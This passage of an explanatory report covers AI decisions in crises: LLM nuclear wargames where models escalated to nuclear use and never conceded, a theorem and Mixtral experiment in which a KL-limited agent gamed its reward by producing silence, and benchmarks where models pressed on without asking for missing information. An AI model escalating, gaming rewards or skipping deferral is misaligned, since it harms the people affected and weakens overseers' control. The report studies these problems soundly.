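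The models picked the same option as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Picking at random would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the number of options, so agreement in the second round was hardly better than chance. Part of the drop occurred because the wildfire scenario, which produced the most agreement, had only one round and so raised only the first-round figure. Also, each role apparently had only one student group, and another group might have chosen differently.

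### Nuclear crises without human players

Payne (2026) used no human players in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

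At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

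| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins exclude the three games in which a model played itself.)

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 usually threatened stronger action than it took, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Gemini had relied on a pattern that held only until the deadline was close, much as ALVINN relied on the ditch being on the right, which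 was true in only one direction of travel. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of a deadline is hard to separate from that of the scenario's other features.

The 95 percent figure is alarming, but it has no human baseline because no human experts played this game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how leaders decide. Their explanation for the escalation amounts to poor coverage in the training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve at length, but contains little about how to accept a defeat. Governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore have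 been exposed to many threats and few examples of restraint. This is plausible, though Panda and Reddie concede that it is hard to know how much such material influences a model.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the rules of the game instead. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute, and the models playing them set their own goals. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter. Their players also described moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which could be another reason the results differ from Payne's.

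### Asking the same question five times

A single game may also be a poor guide to what a model would do next time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

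A language model that samples its answers at random, as these did, lacks the consistency that helped Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians. But no humans answered these scenarios, and experts might be just as inconsistent. Consistency also doesn't prove good judgment. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, yet it chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

That is still far below Payne's 95 percent of games, partly because each game includes many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of such games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one. The rest of the difference must come from the models, the scenarios and how the two sides react to each other's moves.

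In otherwise identical situations, the models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies. A difference caused by language is harder to justify. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found some models far less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), people with different native languages largely agreed on how urgent a crisis message was, but a model's rating of the same scenario changed with the language of the prompt.

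### Improvising with everyday objects

Wargames with a menu of actions show what players choose, but not whether they could devise something new. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested that more directly with 1,683 written problems, each with a goal and a list of objects. In one, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza and has an iron, an electric kettle, foil and a few other things, but the iron must not touch the pizza. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and holding it in steam from the kettle, while a person suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it. Most of the problems require using an object for something it was not made for. For the 377 that have no solution, the right answer is to say so and explain why.

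The researchers gave a sample of 323 problems to 252 people in the UK and to seven models. A randomly chosen human answer was right 65.1 percent of the time. Most of the models scored between 35 and 42 percent, and the best two, GPT-4 and Claude 2, also did worse than people. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared several answers to each problem. Most of the human answers were right on 79.3 percent of the problems, and most of GPT-4's were right on 73.3 percent. People did better with household problems, while GPT-4 did better where specialized knowledge helped, such as the fact that garlic water repels aphids.

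Tian and colleagues then examined 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions. The most common error, at 42.4 percent, was using a tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses. The lieutenant on the highway overpass made the same kind of mistake when he tried to hold a slender woman with a ladder belt. In other cases GPT-4 used tools that were not on the list (16.9 percent), misjudged sizes and shapes (10.8 percent) or ignored a stated restriction (9.5 percent). It also often proposed solutions to problems that had none, which in an emergency would mean acting when it should have handed the decision to someone else.

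Asking GPT-4 to check whether each step was physically possible, and to revise its plan until it was, cut the share of unworkable solutions by 9.7 percentage points. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) and *CreativityBench* (2026) both reported a trial of 100 MacGyver problems with GPT-4.1-mini. Prompting it to reason about what each object could do made its answers somewhat more creative but barely more correct. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so this is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Apple's robot-arm experiments are more informative because they tested whether an improvised grasp lifted the fruit. In MacGyver, people judge whether a plan would work without carrying it out, and in the 2026 trial another language model made that judgment.

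### Advice for a chemical emergency

*ChEmREF* (2025) is closer to ordinary emergency work. In one of its tasks, models say what responders should do about a hazardous chemical. A language model scored the answers against the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, the standard reference for American first responders. To check the scores, an emergency medical technician certified in hazardous materials reviewed 96 answers from the two best models and the worst. The technician's judgments broadly matched the automatic scores.

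This supports the scoring method, but it comes from one reviewer, and a high score means that the advice matched a published procedure. A spill the guidebook doesn't cover would have no reference answer. The test therefore measures how well a model recalls what responders already know, which is useful in most emergencies but insufficient in an unprecedented one. *ChEmREF* also warns that partly correct advice can be dangerous. If the advice is right about protective clothing but wrong about evacuation distance, responders may not discover the error until people are hurt.

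### Novelty that can be checked

A system trained on human examples can handle some new problems. In November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, a language model whose training includes reinforcement learning, and there was no earlier proof for the model to copy.

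In mathematics, unlike in most emergencies, people can check an answer before they have to rely on it. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A failed attempt uses only time and computing power, so a model can make many. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent. The checker can identify any that work and provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs.

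In a crisis, a planner can generate 500 plans too, but has to pick one without a reliable checker. Let p be the share of plans that would work and f the chance that the check passes a bad plan. If the check passes every good plan, the share of approved plans that would actually work is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.01 and f = 0, as with a perfect proof checker, the share is 100 percent. With f = 0.05 it falls to 17 percent, and generating more plans does not raise it. The lieutenant's mental run-through was a check of this kind. It correctly rejected the harness, and it passed the belt.

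In many emergencies, people can test some decisions but not others. The crew of Flight 232 learned to steer by changing the thrust a little at high altitude, watching the wings and trying again, but they could not rehearse the landing. The chiefs at the oil fire could try one way of delivering foam after another because the full tank never ruptured. On the Vincennes, a missile launch allowed no second attempt. A model's success in mathematics is a reason to expect useful new ideas from it in all these cases, but it justifies trusting those ideas only where someone can test them before lives depend on them.

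A good simulator would make more decisions testable, as it did for the engineers who taught a computer to fly a plane using only engine thrust. Those engineers could rely on known physics, but no comparable equations predict how a foreign government will react to a misfire. A model that practices against a simulated government may therefore learn patterns that exist only in the simulation.

### What a written crisis leaves out

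When a language model also acts as the referee, plans that would fail in reality may succeed in the simulation. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns that the model's words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. If a player proposed the ladder belt, a referee without information about how the belt fits could declare the woman safe. Matlin argues that no wargame with language models should inform plans or crisis responses without a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. People already use models as players. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against a human NATO team in an Arctic conflict. The exercise was meant to evaluate the AI itself, a kind of use Matlin accepts.

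All of these tests also describe the situation in words, as DARPA's triage program did, which favors the models because someone has already decided what to mention. A briefing based on the Vincennes crew's reports would have described the airplane as descending, and even perfect reasoning from that briefing could have led to the wrong decision.

Language models don't tire, so the lack of fatigue in wargames probably favors people. Wargames are usually short, and players can rest beforehand, whereas the crews at the oil fire worked in extreme cold for days. The lack of real consequences could affect both people and models. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain the American and Soviet leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may not share it. But human players also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that wargames push people toward action more than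 real life does. Experts may therefore be bolder in a game than they would be in office.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Fictional countries and a numbered list of moves are strong hints. A model that treats a crisis as a game might act more aggressively than it would in a real one, or more carefully if it expects to be graded on restraint. Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only pretending to be military leaders, and the choices did not detectably change. But both versions of the prompt described a wargame, so the experiment could not show what the models would have advised in a crisis they believed was real.

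## When an imitator should stop or ask: proofs and tests

Most of those simulated crises required a decision on every turn, whereas a deployed system can usually stop and let someone else decide. Researchers have worked out when an imitator should do this and have proved that certain imitators would ask at the right moments. But the proofs assume conditions that often don't hold in a crisis, and in tests, working systems often failed to ask when they were confident but wrong.

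### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

In the simplest version of the problem, a question costs some of a person's time and always gets the right answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for this case. If the system's choice is right with probability p, it should ask whenever p is below

1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake).

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the system should ask whenever its estimated chance of being right is below 75 percent.

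In an emergency, waiting for an answer does harm, the helper may be wrong, and the answer may never come, in which case the system needs a fallback. With these included, the system should defer when

(1 − p)C > D + r·h·C + (1 − r)F.

The left side is the expected loss from acting, where C is the harm from a wrong action. The right side is the expected loss from handing over, where D is the harm from waiting, r is the chance that help comes in time, h is the chance that the helper decides wrongly, and F is the harm from the fallback.

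Suppose a firefighting robot is 90 percent sure it should keep spraying a burning room. Its designer assigns a loss of 100 to a wrong decision, so the expected loss from acting is 10. Waiting for an officer adds a loss of 2. The officer answers in time in 80 percent of cases, and 5 percent of those answers are wrong. If no answer comes, the robot backs out and the fire spreads, which is a loss of 15. The expected loss from asking is therefore 2 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.2 × 15 = 9. This is less than 10, so the robot should ask.

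Small changes can reverse the decision. If the officer answers only half the time, perhaps because many machines are calling at once, handing over carries a loss of 12 and the robot should keep spraying. If the officer still answers only half the time but the robot can hold the fire at the doorway, the loss from the fallback drops to 5, the loss from handing over drops to 7, and the robot should ask. A good fallback can make up for a slow helper, but the drivers who waited for instructions with truckloads of ice after Hurricane Katrina had neither a good fallback nor a quick helper.

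The rule also needs an accurate p. Suppose the robot is right only 60 percent of the time in fires like this one. The expected loss from acting is then 40, but the robot still calculates 10. If the officer answers half the time, the robot keeps spraying, and its expected loss is 28 higher than if it asked. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved for their simpler rule that the expected loss rises with the size of such a bias, in either direction. An accurate p is hard to get when nothing like the situation is on record.

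### Why more records do not settle a new case

One careful way to imitate is to consider many models of the demonstrator at once. A Bayesian imitator starts by giving each model a weight, called its prior, and raises or lowers the weight according to how well the model predicts what the demonstrator does. For two models A and B,

odds after the records = odds before × P_A(records) / P_B(records),

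where P_A(records) is the probability that model A gave to the recorded actions.

Suppose A models a fire captain who keeps spraying as long as there are flames, and B models one who does the same but orders everyone out if the room stays hot. If water cooled the room in every recorded fire, A and B assign the same probability to every recorded action, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds never change. An imitator that starts with A four times as likely as B will have the same odds after ten million ordinary fires. The records do eliminate models that predict ordinary fires badly, which makes the imitator better at ordinary fires.

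Even if the records included a basement fire in which the room stayed hot, some other event would still be the first of its kind. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, call an event unprecedented if it has not happened before, whether or not it changes the right action. They measure how simple an event is by the length of the shortest computer program that can recognize it. They proved that as a history grows longer, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep running into new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

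### Tying a reward-seeking agent to an imitator

This gap matters more when reinforcement learning builds on the imitator, as it does in language models. Because the scores that guide this training are imperfect, developers often penalize the model for moving too far from the original imitator, which they call the base policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)),

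where π(a) is the probability that the new agent takes action a and β(a) is the probability that the base policy takes it. If the agent always does something that the base policy would do one time in 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the base policy would never do it, the divergence is infinite.

The penalty works well if the base policy is the demonstrator. But a careful imitator with little data cannot rule out actions that the demonstrator would never take. If the imitator gives such an action one chance in 1,000, the agent can take it every time for a penalty of 6.9, even though the agent's divergence from the real demonstrator is infinite.

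Cohen and colleagues proved that new events make this problem severe for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any model of the demonstrator. Construct a twin that behaves identically until a certain new event, and from then on pursues the agent's reward almost as well as possible.
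2. The twin's program is longer, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for a plan. Each extra bit halves its prior weight. If it needs 20 extra bits, it starts with about a millionth of the original model's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay the same.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the twin's plan a probability of roughly one in a million. The agent can follow the plan from then on for a single charge of 20 bits, which is about 14 on the scale used above.

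An imitator acting alone would almost never take an action to which it assigns a one-in-a-million probability, but an agent trained to find high rewards can seek that action out. The size of the penalty does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent runs. More training data raises the penalty only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem shows that a penalty of this kind would do little to prevent an agent from waiting for a new event and then misbehaving, not that an agent will do so.

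Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice using Mixtral, an open language model much weaker than today's best. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's. The agent received a higher reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from the base model at 10 in some runs and 20 in others, over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

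With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply reliably scored 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With a limit of 10, it produced this silence only part of the time. A limit of 10 allows behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." The agent incurred most of its penalty early, while establishing the silence, and maintaining it added little. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's transcripts to those of the agent with a limit of 20 in 88.7 percent of comparisons.

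The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small allowance to switch an imitator permanently to simple behavior that no demonstrator displayed. It did not test a new event, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not confirm their claim that high-reward plans tend to be simple. The theorem concerns an ideal that no computer can run, so it gives reason for caution about real systems but does not predict what they will do.

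### A cautious imitator

An imitator could respond to its own ignorance by asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one that does this at every step:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
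2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities, and asks the demonstrator with the probability that is left over.
4. If it asked, it uses the answer to update the weights.

Suppose one plausible model gives spraying a probability of 0.9 and leaving 0.1, while another gives 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it sprays with probability 0.2, leaves with 0.1 and asks with the remaining 0.7. An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal weights would average the models, spray with probability 0.55, leave with 0.45 and never ask.

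The cautious imitator asks because its models disagree, not because the action is hard to predict. If both models give each of two actions a probability of 0.5, the lowest values add up to 1 and the imitator has no reason to ask, since the demonstrator really does vary. Captains A and B agree about every ordinary fire, so the imitator handles those alone. But in the first basement fire, A would certainly spray and B would certainly leave, so both lowest values are 0 and the imitator is certain to ask.

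Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the correct model of the demonstrator stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the correct model's prior weight. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this bound is 99 percent. As long as the correct model stays, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be, because the lowest probability among the plausible models cannot exceed the correct one. The imitator therefore never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. They also proved that events that are very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, although this bound is much weaker.

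The imitator also asks less and less as it learns. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

(number of actions) × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

This limit is finite but enormous. With two actions and the values of w and α above, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so a system that decides once a second could ask every time for more than a trillion years without exceeding it. In a toy problem, the imitator asked far fewer times. It started with 531,441 possible models of a travel agency employee and learned how the employee chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

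Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose using this cautious imitator as the base policy for reinforcement learning. As long as the correct model stays plausible, an agent diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator, so any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator also holds for its divergence from the demonstrator. This prevents the agent from exploiting the imitator's uncertainty. When no action satisfies the limit, the agent also has to ask.

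Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a realistic task. The full version must consider every possible program. Restricting it to fast programs makes it computable in principle, but there are still far too many to check. With neural networks, it is hard to find all the plausible models, including those that match the records perfectly and differ only in what they do in a basement fire. Engineers can train several networks on the same records and compare them, but all of them may learn to keep spraying. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this shortcut where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover the possibilities that matter.

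The proofs also assume that the correct model is among those considered and that the designer can guess its prior weight well enough to choose α. The demonstrator must be available, and know what to do, whenever the imitator asks.

### Stopping at the first disagreement

SeqRejectron, the method behind the stopping policy that Goel and colleagues proposed, replaces the huge collection of models with a small committee. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, it works as follows:

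1. It finds all the candidate policies that reproduce every recorded action, and picks one of them to act.
2. From the rest, it selects a few validators, which are policies that will check the acting policy at every step.
3. In the new environment, the acting policy continues as long as every validator would take the same action. It stops at the first disagreement.

Using every remaining candidate policy as a validator would be too strict. Among a million policies that fit the records, at least one will disagree in almost any new situation, so the system would stop immediately. The committee of validators has to be small but still catch most departures from the expert, even though nobody knows which candidate matches the expert.

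The proof that such a committee exists starts from a symmetry. If 21 policies are drawn at random from the same pool, with 20 serving as validators and the last as the expert, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy. The chance that the expert disagrees before any validator does is therefore at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. An argument from game theory extends this bound to any particular candidate, if the method chooses its committees at random from a suitable distribution. The size of the committee does not depend on how many steps the task has.

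Goel and colleagues prove that their policy is complete and sound. Complete means that it rarely stops in the environment where it was trained. Sound means that in the new environment, until it stops, it does almost as well as the expert would have. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a policy that always stops is sound and one that never stops is complete.

However, the method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment to choose the validators. The recordings do not need to include the expert's actions, so they could be dashcam videos from a new city that show where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The method does need many recordings, though. With a million candidate policies and 100,000 recordings from each environment, one setting of the theorem guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, a stopping rate of at most 3.9 percent in the old environment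 and an extra cost of at most 22 percent of the maximum in the new one. These are worst-case limits, and far fewer recordings may be enough in practice.

No such recordings exist for a first-ever crisis, so SeqRejectron would have had nothing to select its validators with on Flight 232. It could help a driving system move to a city where people already drive, or a sepsis model move to another hospital. The cautious imitator doesn't need such recordings because it asks a live expert instead.

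Goel and colleagues also analyze a version in which the expert takes over when the policy stops. Its guarantee covers performance over the whole run, including after the handover. This matters in emergencies because a policy could perform well until it stops but leave the expert with a situation nobody can rescue.

One experiment tested a simplified version with three validators on a simulated moon lander. The system learned from 30 landings without wind and was then given 30 recordings of the expert landing in a sideways wind. At a suitable setting, it almost never handed over in calm conditions but often did in wind. The result shows that the idea can work on a small problem, although the simplified version lacks the full method's guarantees.

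### Confident errors in games

Most working systems use the policy's own uncertainty, which is easier to compute. A common measure is entropy, which is 0 bits when the policy puts all its probability on one action and 1 bit when it splits its probability evenly between two. The system asks for help when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

Entropy can be a misleading signal of when to ask. Suppose a policy trained on ordinary fires gives continued spraying a probability of 0.98 in a basement fire. Its entropy is 0.14 bits. When two doors lead safely into the same room and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, its entropy is 1 bit. If the policy asks only when its entropy exceeds 0.5 bits, it will ask which door to use but not whether to leave the burning house. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) likewise warns that a language model's low entropy does not mean its answer is correct.

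Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested such signals in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, but it made the same kind of mistake as ALVINN with its ditch. It learned to run right, and ran past the coin when the researchers moved it. The researchers then let the agent hand individual moves to an expert program, and tried each method on 1,000 levels.

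All five signals based on the agent's action probabilities improved its results. But the agent mostly asked for help at the wall on the far right, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it passed the coin, the one thing that had changed. Asking at random moments worked better than any of the five signals, and about as well as anomaly detection on the game's images or the agent's internal activity.

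The researchers also trained two asking rules directly on the changed levels, to see what was possible. A rule given the screen image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A rule given only the agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was visible, and used ledges as its cue instead. Because running to the right had been enough, the agent's network had apparently never learned to represent the coin, so its uncertainty could not reflect whether the coin was there.

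Random questions work because their timing does not depend on the agent's blind spots, but it may take many steps for one to occur. If an agent asks with probability 5 percent at each step and any question in the next 20 steps would prevent the mistake, it has a 64 percent chance of asking soon enough. If everything depends on one step, such as launching a missile, the chance is 5 percent.

A larger comparison suggests that CoinRun was not a special case. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built YRC-Bench, a set of tests in which an agent must decide at each step whether to act or let an expert take over. The agent cannot practice with the expert or see the changed environment beforehand, much as in a real emergency. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies.

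No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Danesh and colleagues also trained a rule with full access to the expert and the changed environment, to estimate how well an agent could do. In many of the games and robot tasks, the ordinary methods did much worse than this rule, mainly because they were limited to simple rules, such as a threshold on one number. The experts were programs and every question carried the same fixed penalty, so the results don't show how often a busy person would put up with random questions.

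### Robots that learn when to ask

Engineers can also adjust a system's confidence by checking it against known answers. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) does this with a robot arm that places cups in bins and blocks in holes. The arm's policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a second network predicts the result of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the results in words and estimates which one the user wanted. It can also choose "none of the above".

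By default, the vision-language model was overconfident. For instance, a user might ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten proposals used the right-hand hole, the model tended to choose it, even though the user might have been left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this error by having the model list what the user might mean before it judged the proposals.

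They then applied conformal prediction, a method for turning confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. They collected 80 practice cases with known answers and chose a cutoff low enough to include every acceptable answer in 69 of them. In a new case, the robot keeps each option whose score passes the cutoff. If only one proposal remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls.

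In the cup task, choosing among proposals without this adjustment had raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Asking questions added another 15 points in ambiguous cases. The robot also needed less physical help. A person controlled it for about 6 percent of each run, compared with 16 percent when it asked for help based on disagreement among several networks. In the block task, the figures were 5 and 26 percent.

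The method is designed to include the right answer in at least 85 percent of cases, but only if new cases come from the same source as the practice cases, as they did in this experiment. The 85 percent is also an average over all cases, so if one case in 200 is an emergency, a robot could be wrong in every emergency and still meet the target.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Its method, ConformalDAgger, predicts a range for the expert's next action. Whenever the expert acts, the method widens the range if the action fell outside it and narrows it slightly otherwise. The robot asks for help when the range becomes too wide.

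In a simulation, a robot arm learned to carry a cup to a certain place, and in the fifth session the expert changed the destination. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert help rose immediately from about 20 to 60 percent. With a method that relied on disagreement among three networks, it rose only to about 30 percent, because all three had learned from the same demonstrations and tended to agree on the old goal. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead of the expert's goal, ConformalDAgger had no clear advantage.

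ConformalDAgger relies on corrections to detect its errors. In the simulation, the expert had a 20 percent chance of intervening unasked at each step, which probably exposed the change before the robot's own uncertainty would have. This is useful when an expert is watching and early mistakes do little harm, but the correction comes too late if the first mistake decides the outcome.

### Language models and missing information

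Language models have the same difficulty in judging their own reliability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight of them decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. They estimated each model's confidence from how often it chose to pass the decision to a person. The models were overconfident in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent, but for particular types of case it was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

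The researchers then trained a small model to compare the expected costs step by step. When the prompt included a measured accuracy for that type of case, the model chose correctly between acting and asking essentially every time, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84 percent of the time. The model could apply the rule easily when given this accuracy, p, but nobody has measured p for an unprecedented situation.

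Other signals may help somewhat. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compared methods for deciding when to interrupt a language-model agent with guidance. Methods that used only the entropy of the model's words and the number of steps taken raised scores by at most 1.0 point. A method that learned from a wider range of uncertainty signals scored highest in 11 of 12 settings. Interrupting every run could lower scores, by 9.9 points for one model on one set of tasks.

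The clearest evidence about when language models ask comes from Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information in each. In one task, a model has to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but nothing defines "quick". The models could ask a simulated person for help. The table shows how often the models completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

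| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop partly reflects the strict scoring, because a model had to fill every gap to complete a task. If a model fills each gap with probability 80 percent, it will fill all four in a task only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). But Claude filled only 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks and 35 percent in the programming tasks, and GPT-5.4 filled only 23 and 27 percent. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

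The GPT models usually made an assumption and continued without detecting that anything was missing. Gemini's questions covered more of the gaps in the database tasks, but many were vague or irrelevant. Sometimes a model identified its uncertainty and still went ahead with a wrong answer. A better measure of uncertainty would not have prevented those errors.

Many gaps also became visible only once the work had begun. When Claude could explore the database, it filled 61 percent of the gaps, but when it could only read the instructions, it filled 11 percent. Similarly, nothing seemed wrong to the captain above the basement fire until he saw that the water had no effect. A system that decides only at the start whether to defer would miss such evidence.

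Training can improve how a model asks for missing information. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for filling gaps while asking few irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. But the simulated person it questioned had a stored answer for every gap, so the model wasn't trained for cases like Flight 232, where United's engineers had no answer for the crew.

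## Waymo's robotaxis in outages, floods and police roadblocks

On December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco sent so many requests for help at once that some stood waiting in the middle of the street. The people receiving the requests had the answer, unlike United's engineers. Waymo, a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 3,000 of these taxis on American roads in early 2026 and about 4,500 by November. They carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so a car that cannot determine what to do has to get advice remotely or stop.

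### What the cars learn from people

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of skilled human driving. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its cars have since driven far more miles autonomously than people drove for those recordings, and the company trains on these miles too. A program called the Critic searches the driving logs for poor behavior. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each case and adds it to the training data. It also trains the system in a simulator with reinforcement learning.

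This kind of training still uses some imitation. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes Waymo research in which a model predicts a vehicle's next movement the way a language model predicts the next word. When the recorded paths come from human drivers, this is close to behavior cloning.

On the road, several other parts contribute to each decision. One network combines data from the cameras, the radar and the lidar, which measures distances with lasers. Detailed maps show what the street normally looks like. A vision-language model built with Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the model can suggest turning around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this model is too slow to steer the car, so it only gives hints. A separate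 program checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.

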